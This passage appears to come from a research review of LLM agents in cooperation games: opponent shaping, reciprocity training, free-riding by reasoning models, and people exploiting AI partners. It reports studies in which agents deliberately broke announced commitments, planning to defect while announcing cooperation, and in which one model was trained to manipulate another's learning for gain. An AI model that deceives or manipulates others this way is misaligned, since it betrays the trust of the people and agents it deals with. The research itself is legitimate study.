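GPT-OSS stayed fixed while Qwen trained against it. A model that keeps training on its own games could in principle learn to defend itself, but an opponent could also manipulate what it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language model to influence what another learned, a technique called opponent shaping.

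Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model from Google. They played 20-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. The ordinary learner saw the previous round and was updated after every game to raise its score in that game. The shaper was updated only after a series of five games, to raise its total over the whole series. Its prompt also included a running count of each outcome in the series. The shaper could therefore learn to score lower in one game if that made the learner easier to exploit in the next.

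Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 point a round each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10, which is 0.90 less than under mutual defection. Compared with the 3.00 each would have earned from mutual cooperation, the shaper gained 0.96 out of a possible 1 and the learner lost 2.90. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that none of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies could earn as much as this shaper.

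The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The learner was still cooperating at the end.

That seems a strange thing to learn, since defecting would have raised the learner's payoff from 0 to 1 in almost every round. A likely explanation is that a learner discovers the value of a move only by trying it, so once it has almost stopped defecting, it gets very few chances to find out that defecting would raise its payoff. The researchers did not test this explanation. They measured the final scores in games played after training had stopped, so the scores don't show how long the exploitation would last against a learner that kept experimenting.

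Extra information alone did not produce the effect. When an ordinary learner received a count of the outcomes in the current game, both players still finished with 1.00 point. The shaper also succeeded against learners with different initial cooperation rates. Learners that initially cooperated about 75 percent of the time finished with 0.01 points a round, and those that started at about 25 percent finished with 0.07.

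The same method worked in other games. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random. The shaper nevertheless won 0.99 points a round from the learner. In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the shaper earned 2.98 points and the learner earned 1.01.

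Shaping can also be benign, depending on what the shaper is rewarded for. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 without changing the learner's payoffs, the shaper led the learner to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86 points a round. These results come from a two-billion-parameter model that answered with a single letter, so they may not carry over to large models or to games with conversation.

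### Training an agent to reciprocate

Piche's team wanted an agent that would cooperate without letting others exploit it. They adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that needs only a small change to ordinary training. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better the player did from that point on than in the other games of the same group. Advantage Alignment replaces this number with

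Cₜ = Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹A₁).

Aₜ is the agent's advantage in round t, and Bₜ is the opponent's. The factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of more distant rounds. β sets the strength of the extra term, and setting it to 0 leaves ordinary self-interested training.

The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far. The extra term strengthens moves that help the opponent if the game has gone well, and moves that hurt the opponent if it has gone badly. An opponent that learns from its own results should then find that it does best by treating the agent well.

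Suppose the opponent defected in round one, which gave the agent an advantage of −2. With the values Piche's team used for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the sum in brackets is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. If retaliating in round two gives the opponent an advantage of −3, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (−1.8) = +2.43, so training favours retaliation. If forgiving gives the opponent an advantage of +1, the term is −0.81, so training discourages it. (The advantages in this example are invented for illustration.)

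Because two negative numbers also multiply to a positive one, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves when β was too large. The team therefore chose, for each game, the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greed.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B in this way with eight random seeds. On average, each agent played an earlier version of itself in half of its training games, which kept it from adapting only to its own latest habits. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played much like tit-for-tat. They cooperated with cooperators and with copies of themselves, and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected.

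The table shows average points per round in the two splitting games. Full cooperation would earn each player about 128 points in Split No-Comm and 50 in Trust-and-Split, while mutual greed earns 82.5 and 27.5.

| Game | Opponent | Trained agent earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Its own copy | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm | Unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Split No-Comm | Always greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
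| Trust-and-Split | Its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Trained cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trust-and-Split | Trained for self-interest | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Greedy opponents gained little from these agents. In Trust-and-Split, the opponents earned 30.0 points a round, compared with 50.6 against unconditional cooperators and the nearly 50 they would have earned if both sides had cooperated. The trained agents earned only 1.3 points less than they would have if both sides had been greedy.

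Piche and colleagues then repeated the test that GPT-OSS had failed, training new self-interested opponents against the fixed agents. On average across eight seeds, these opponents found no way to exploit the agents and learned to cooperate instead. A longer search or a cleverer opponent might still find a weakness, but opponents trained the same way had learned to exploit GPT-OSS within 50 steps.

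A prompt could not replace the training. The team told a Qwen model without this training to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma but did not reliably sustain cooperation in the splitting games. This result is weak evidence about larger models, which might follow the same instructions better.

The training was unreliable. In each splitting game, two of the eight seeds produced greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from another developer, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed answers. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so better settings might work, but so far the method has succeeded only with Qwen 2.5.

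The trained agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators. Some of this came from the two failed runs, whose agents were greedy. If those agents treated cooperators as the always-greedy opponents did, the agents from the other six runs averaged about 43 points in Trust-and-Split and left the cooperators with about 44, so they did not exploit them. The same estimate for Split No-Comm gives the agents 131 points and the cooperators 114, so even the successful runs appear to have exploited cooperators there. Advantage Alignment still rewards an agent for its own points, and a partner that never retaliates gives the agent no reason to hold back.

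### Promises that models break

Qwen learned to deceive through training aimed at a particular opponent, but models also mislead one another without such training. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in one-shot games where each model publicly announced a move and could then privately choose another. The models made a different move from the one announced in about 56.6 percent of scenarios, and most models usually did so without writing anything to indicate that they knew they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke.

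In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents make their own promises. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and played six games in groups of five, for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then chose its actual move in private. Afterwards it saw everyone's moves and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

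An agent breaks a commitment when its move differs from its announcement. The break counts as premeditated when the announcement also differed from the private plan. For example, an agent might plan to defect, announce that it will cooperate, and then defect. An agent that planned and announced cooperation but then defected has broken its commitment on impulse. The paper's text excludes moves that match neither the plan nor the announcement, but its formula counts them as premeditated if the plan and announcement differed. This discrepancy affects only the three games with more than two possible moves.

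The models' honesty depended on the game. Claude kept every commitment in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9 percent in one where somebody must volunteer to accept a smaller reward. Across games, GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3 and 96.7 percent of its commitments, and Llama broke between 10.2 and 98.6 percent.

In 13 of the 17 combinations of model and game with any broken commitments, more than half of the breaks were premeditated. The share exceeded 90 percent in several of the games with the most broken commitments. It was 4.5 percent for GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where the model had nearly always planned to keep the commitments it broke. These figures depend on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they chose. The prompt may also have encouraged lying, because it told agents to maximise their outcome and asked separately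 what they planned to do and what they would announce.

### When lying pays

Some broken promises harm no one. One of the six games was the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 dollars and is worth 5 to the diner, while an expensive dish costs 8 and is worth 10. Each diner gains 3 dollars if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 dollars if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 dollars more enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra 6 dollars, so the expensive dish is the dominant choice.

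In single-model groups, GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their commitments in this game. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but cooperated by ordering the cheap one, which earned them 2.99.

Honesty could also increase without cooperation improving. The table compares the first and last rounds for two games. In the public-goods game, each agent earns 5 if nobody contributes and 7.50 if everyone contributes everything.

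| Model and game | Commitments broken, round 1 | Commitments broken, round 10 | Payoff, round 1 | Payoff, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Llama, diner's dilemma | 96% | 98% | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Claude, public goods | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
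| Llama, public goods | 89% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |

Claude became much more honest in both games, but it became more cooperative only in the public-goods game. In the diner's dilemma, it simply began to admit that it would order the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 similarly began to admit that it would contribute little in the public-goods game, and its contributions had almost disappeared by the last round.

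Players in the diner's dilemma gained nothing by lying when everyone ordered the expensive dish regardless. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they falsely announced the cheap dish about 90 percent of the time at first, but were announcing their orders truthfully by the fourth round. Each earned 2.00 in both periods.

Llama was easier to exploit. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 a round, while the others earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. The rules would produce these averages if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 percent with Claude. The majority still earned less than the $3 they would have earned through mutual cooperation.

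A lone exploiter among four Llama agents gained far more. GPT-5.2 earned $4.15 a round when it announced first and $6.31 when it announced last, close to the maximum of $6.80. Claude earned $5.99 when it announced first and $5.54 when it announced last. When GPT-5.2 announced last, it earned $3.31 a round more than under mutual cooperation, while the four Llama agents earned about $1.82 each.

Shi and colleagues think the losses occur because Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts its own order to match, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. Consistent with this explanation, Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing the other four agents, than when it announced first. When announcing last, it earned 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

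However, misplaced trust cannot explain everything Llama did. In all-Llama groups, the agents kept ordering the cheap dish even though the others nearly always announced the expensive one and the agents rated their trust in each other at an average of 1.07 out of 5. Misplaced trust also does not predict the result for two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, where the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85 dollars a round, according to the published table. An experimenter could separate trust from a general habit of cooperating by changing only what the other players announce and keeping their orders the same.

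## Free-riders in groups, and rules that restrain them

In a public-goods game, unlike in a two-player game, a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the free-rider, and the harm builds up over several rounds. Suppose Dan never contributes in the four-player game described earlier, and Ann, Ben and Cat lose patience and stop contributing one after another.

| Round | Who contributes | Dan earns | Ann earns | Ben earns | Cat earns |
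|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben, Cat | 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | Ben, Cat | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Cat | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | Nobody | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

If everyone had contributed throughout, each player would have earned 80. Dan, who caused the collapse, loses the least from it, and Cat, the most patient contributor, loses the most. Ann's retaliation in round two also looks exactly like free-riding, because Ben sees only that a second player has stopped contributing and raised her payoff by doing so.

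A single retaliator can't deter Dan. If only Ann stops contributing, Dan earns 20 a round, the same as under full cooperation, and he keeps the extra 5 tokens from round one. If two players stop for good, he earns 15 a round, and free-riding no longer pays if 5 ≤ 5δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. If all three stop, the threshold falls to 1/3. Deterring him therefore takes several players, and deterrence gets weaker in larger groups. In a group of 40 with the same multiplier, one player's withdrawal lowers Dan's earnings by half a token a round.

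### Models that reason before choosing

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested eight models in a single round of this game. Each player had 100 points and chose between contributing all of them and keeping all of them. They compared each ordinary model with a counterpart from the same company that reasons at length before answering, and ran each model 100 times. Their prompt did not tell the models to maximise their points.

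| Company | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

The reasoning model contributed less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Reasoning hardly changed Claude's contributions, and DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points even without reasoning.

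The models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o itself reason in writing. Five or six reasoning steps cut its contributions by about 60 percent, and with fifteen steps it contributed in 33 percent of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o generated was to ensure its self-interest, a goal the prompt had not given it.

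A model that keeps its points in a one-shot game is protecting itself. Placing such a model in a group of contributors for many rounds reveals more.

### Who gains from whom

Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every proportion and repeated each combination 100 times. Each group played ten rounds, but the researchers did not announce the number of rounds. After each round, each agent learned how many of the others had contributed, but not which ones.

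GPT-4o began by contributing about 95 percent of the time and o1 about 20 percent. The table shows the expected points per player per round at those starting rates, calculated from the game's rules. If every player contributed, each would earn 200 points, and a player who always keeps its points earns at least 100.

| Group | Each GPT-4o agent earns | Each o1 agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | – |
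| Three GPT-4o, one o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 |
| Two GPT-4o, two o1 | 120 | 195 |
| One GPT-4o, three o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 |
| Four o1 | – | 120 |

A lone o1 agent earns 32.5 points more than it would under full cooperation, and each of its three GPT-4o partners earns 42.5 fewer. When the group has two o1 agents, neither earns more than it would under full cooperation, though both still earn far more than the GPT-4o agents. A GPT-4o agent grouped with three o1 agents earns less than it would if it never contributed.

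These gaps narrowed as the games went on. GPT-4o contributed less after playing with o1, and o1 contributed more after playing with GPT-4o. In evenly split groups, the two models converged on a contribution rate below 50 percent. The o1 agents out-earned the GPT-4o agents in mixed groups, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points and all-o1 groups 740. (These totals appear to count the whole group's gain over keeping everything, which can't exceed 4,000.)

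GPT-4o defended itself to some extent, but only by withdrawing. When a GPT-4o agent withdrew from a group with a single o1 agent, the other two GPT-4o agents bore most of the loss.

Contributions also fell without a known exploiter in the group. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three agents running on the same model (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o) play ten rounds, and told them the number in advance. In each round an agent either contributed 10 points or kept them, and the multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9.

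At a multiplier of 1.1, a contribution of 10 returns 3.67 points to the player who made it, so a free-rider saves 6.33 points a round. At 2.9 it returns 9.67, so a free-rider saves 0.33 points, while each of the other two players loses 9.67. Free-riding at the higher multiplier therefore harms the others a lot for almost no gain, much as constant defection does against Forgiver.

Contribution rates started at roughly 40 to 60 percent and were generally higher with larger multipliers. They declined over the game, faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones, and by the last rounds most agents had settled on keeping their points. In Li and Shirado's all-GPT-4o groups, agents kept contributing for ten rounds, but they were not told when the game would end. Huynh and colleagues' agents knew when it would end, which may explain the difference, but they were also given selfish or cooperative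 personas, which makes the two experiments hard to compare.

Agents with a selfish persona contributed in at most about 2 percent of rounds. Agents with a cooperative persona often disagreed, and some still contributed late in the game while others in their group kept everything. The number of runs is uncertain because the paper's design lists ten for each condition, but its results mention eight for Claude, ten for Mistral and six for GPT-4o.

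### Sanctions aimed at one player

A fine that falls only on the free-rider avoids harming other contributors, provided somebody is willing to pay to impose it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adapting an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people in 2006. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

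One group allowed sanctions and the other did not. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 more tokens after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away from the member punished.

If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, a free-rider that withholds 20 tokens gains 20 − (1.6 × 20)/7, or about 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, the free-rider loses 18. The contributors can therefore make free-riding unprofitable without hurting one another, but each would be better off leaving the punishment to the other five. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

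The table gives the averages over all rounds. An agent counts as free-riding when it contributes 5 tokens or fewer. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Joined the sanctioning group | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
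| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become free-riders. That describes o1-mini and o1-preview well, but o3-mini at medium effort consistently contributed about half its tokens and never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, compared with five for each of the other models.

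At high effort, o3-mini agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed, even though they contributed more than half their tokens. The likely cause is punishment, which these agents used almost as often as rewards. For each token the punisher spends, the target loses three, so four are destroyed in total.

Gürerk's human participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every time they rewarded. All the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o hardly punished. Rewards can also discourage free-riding, but only if free-riders don't receive them and each contributor collects more than about 15 tokens a round. Because every group consisted of copies of one model, the experiment doesn't show how a determined free-rider would do among agents that reward generously and rarely punish.

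Li and Shirado's experiment gives some reason to doubt that ordinary models would stop a free-rider. Each model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had behaved badly. When that player had taken points from somebody else, GPT-4o punished in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. When the player had failed to return the model's own generosity, GPT-4o punished in only 13 percent and o1 in 4 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both situations, so only some models are reluctant to defend themselves.

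### Taking too much from a shared resource

Some groups share a resource that already exists, and the free-rider is the member who takes too much. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one boat takes 20 while the others carry on taking 10, the lake holds 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, when the boats empty it. The other four can save the lake by cutting their catch to 7.5 tonnes each, but then they catch less so that the fifth boat can keep taking 20 tonnes every month.

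In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim around three dilemmas of this kind. Five agents running on the same model discuss the resource and decide how much to take. Only the largest and most powerful models of the time sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Communication between the agents was key to their success.

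Those runs measured self-restraint among copies of one model. Piatti and colleagues came closer to testing exploitation when they added a greedy newcomer to the group. They found that the newcomer made the outcome more unequal and sometimes ended cooperation. Likewise, in the fishing example, the outcome is unequal if the other boats give way, and cooperation ends if they don't.

A replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), uses the same three scenarios and discusses the possibility that the failures occur because agents don't foresee the long-term effects of what they take. It suggests adding a sentence to the prompt that tells each agent the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. This warning could help agents that overfish by mistake, but it doesn't give them a way to stop a newcomer who doesn't mind if the resource shrinks.

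### Changing the rules of the game

These defences all depend on how the agents behave, as does Advantage Alignment, the training method that made small models reciprocate. Changing the rules of the game can instead protect a group by making contributing the best choice, even for a player whose only goal is to maximise its own points.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rules in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers tried every combination of models three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed from round to round. They told each agent to maximise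 its own points.

With no added rule, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected, including the two that don't reason at length. By 2026, then, free-riding was no longer limited to reasoning models. But the instruction to maximise points may explain much of the free-riding. GPT-4o free-rode about 80 percent of the time in this public-goods game, compared with 4 percent in Li and Shirado's, where it was not told to maximise points and did not have to reason step by step.

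Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of rule:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with an 80 percent chance after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round and saw their new partners' past moves. In a fuller version, they also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Each player could hand its decision to a mediator, which chose one action for everyone who had done so. The action depended on how many had delegated, and the players knew the plan in advance.
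- **Contracts.** Players could sign an agreement that attached a payment or a charge to each action. It took effect only if everyone signed, and the experimenters' software then enforced it.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for any proposals it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random.

A good mediator contributes if everybody delegates and keeps the points if anybody stays out, so a player who stays out can't exploit those who delegated. A good contract charges free-riders enough to remove their gain. Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can each support full cooperation among self-interested players, provided that future rounds are likely enough for the last two. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't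 guarantee cooperation.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The public-goods column shows the published scores converted to this scale.

| Rule | All four games | Public-goods game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
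| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' moves only | 32% | 17% | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | 10% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

Repetition achieved 77 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma, which is played by a pair, and 33 percent in the public-goods game, which is played by a group. In both games, a cooperator gives the others twice what it gives up, and permanent retaliation by everyone deters defection when δ is at least 1/2. The models played both games at δ = 0.8, so the theory predicts no difference. The extra player in the public-goods game is the most obvious explanation for the gap, though the models may also have learned the prisoner's dilemma better in training.

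Reputation restrained free-riders less than any other rule. In the first round of the public-goods game, before anyone had a record, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode at least half the time. Models also defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They had no easy way to distinguish a partner who had been exploiting someone from one who had been retaliating. A fuller history could in principle have shown the difference, but it made cooperation even rarer.

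### Whether the rules hold under pressure

Tewolde and colleagues also examined what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. They started with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares 1,000 times by the rule

new share of model i ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × average payoff of model i).

Without any such rule, this selection removed the more cooperative models and lowered payoffs almost to the level of universal defection. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it had the opposite effect, and the surviving mix of models cooperated almost completely. A model that profits by exploiting weak partners earns less as those partners disappear. In one public-goods simulation with contracts, Qwen fell from second-best model to second-worst.

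This is evidence that the rules reward cooperation among these six models. It is weaker evidence that the rules would withstand a determined exploiter, because selection changes how common each model is but not how it plays. Piche's team trained an opponent to find GPT-OSS's particular weaknesses, but this study included no such opponent. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built or trained to exploit others to future work.

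A rule can also be badly designed. One sample mediator in the published prompts cooperates whether one or two players delegate, so a player who delegates alone can be exploited. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 percent of the mediators that models proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but the rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the public-goods game and the traveler's dilemma. GPT-4o and Qwen also often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have benefited them.

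Contracts carry a greater risk, because payments between players can exceed anything at stake in the original game. Another sample in the prompts charges a player 2 points for one action and pays it 5 points, which the other players fund, for the other action. If three players signed this contract for the public-goods game, with the charge on contributing, a lone contributor would end the round with −6.5 points, compared with 0.5 without a contract.

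Something similar may have happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the public-goods game. Contracts raised the group's earnings more than any other rule, but Claude averaged 0.85 points under them, less than the 1 point each player earns when everyone free-rides. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, though its average is very uncertain, with a margin of 0.62 points either way.

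## How people treat a cooperative AI partner

People may be more willing to cheat a program than another person. If so, a cooperative agent will earn less than a person who makes the same moves. Many experiments have found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other, a gap that Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) call the machine penalty.

People may defect against an AI partner because they expect it to defect, in which case a reputation for cooperating would lead them to cooperate. But if they defect because they expect it to cooperate, the same reputation would encourage them to exploit it. The games that Akata's team ran between people and GPT-4 cannot distinguish these motives, because the participants did not know whether they were playing a machine.

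### One-shot games against a program that copied people

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested the two motives against each other in nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each participant played one game once, for money, and knew whether the partner was another person or an AI.

The researchers recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game, then programmed the "AI" to cooperate at the same rate. They told most participants that the AI's developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The AI was not a language model and could not talk, and because the two sides met only once, it could not retaliate in a later game.

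In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for itself with nothing for the first player. In the other three games in the table, both players choose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 0. Chicken has the same payoffs, except that both players get 0 if both defect and a lone cooperator gets 20. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 100 if both cooperate, and a defector always gets 50.

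| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected roughly as much cooperation from the AI as from people, so mistrust does not explain why they cooperated with it less. The gap in cooperation was widest where exploiting the partner carried no risk. Second players in the Trust game already knew that the AI had cooperated, and only about a third of them cooperated in return. At that rate, an AI that trusted its partner averaged about 24 points, less than the 30 it could have secured by ending the game. A person who did the same averaged about 53.

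The Stag Hunt tested whether people wanted to beat the machine. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. Few participants did this to either human or AI partners, which suggests that those who exploited the AI in the other games wanted more points rather than to beat it.

For the last experiment, Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the first player passes a decision to the second, who can take a safe payoff or pass the decision back. Passing it back is a pure kindness, because it is risky and cannot earn the second player anything extra. The first player then chooses between a dollar for each player and two dollars for itself with nothing for the other. Of the first players who received this kindness, 43 percent shared the money when their partner was a person, compared with 22 percent when it was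 the AI. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner had been the AI.

The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. The researchers used one-sided tests, which detect a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.056 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.05 for Chicken, around the conventional threshold for significance. For second players in the Trust game, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in a million experiments.

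### The same games in Japan

How readily people exploit machines may depend partly on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played translated versions of the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with the 604 Americans who had played the same games. This time the AI copied the Japanese participants' cooperation rates.

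In the Trust game, second players in Japan cooperated with a person 66 percent of the time and with the AI 56 percent of the time, compared with 75 and 34 percent in the United States. An AI that trusted its partner in Japan would therefore have averaged about 39 points, more than it would have earned by not trusting. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with people 41 percent of the time and with the AI 42 percent of the time.

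Participants in Japan who had exploited a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than those in the United States, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues conclude that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data don't establish this. Among participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69 percent cooperated with a person and 61 percent with the AI when the two games were combined. That gap could be chance or a real difference that the sample was too small to detect. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan, though most of it comes from the Trust game.

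The American data are from 2019 and the Japanese data from 2021, so the pandemic or growing familiarity with AI might have changed behaviour. The pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Americans who played the Trust game in 2020 still exploited the AI.

### When somebody else receives the machine's earnings

People may feel that taking points from a program harms no one, because a program has no use for money. Fewer people might exploit an agent if they knew that a person, such as a trading agent's customer, would bear the loss.

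In the 2020 experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People were still keen to exploit it in the Trust game. In Chicken, they cooperated more than the earlier participants had, but the researchers attribute this partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The researchers also note that paying an unnamed institution differs from paying a particular person.

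*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment at Jaume I University in Spain in which an artificial agent played the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a human. In one-shot games, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent. Participants who said they expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to defect against the agent than against a person.

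A human's payoff was at stake whichever partner the participants faced. If participants believed this, the difference must have come from who made the decisions. The belief that nobody gets hurt may still encourage some people to exploit machines, but correcting that belief does not remove the penalty.

These results also count against the idea that people will cooperate with a machine if they play it for long enough. Karpus and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues with a similar result. An algorithm induced people to cooperate over repeated rounds, but cooperation collapsed when they knew they were playing a machine.

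The one-shot results from Spain and the United States conflict less than they seem to, because the Spanish experiment used the prisoner's dilemma and not the Trust game. The American effect was weak in the prisoner's dilemma and strong in the Trust game.

### Open-ended games with GPT-5.2

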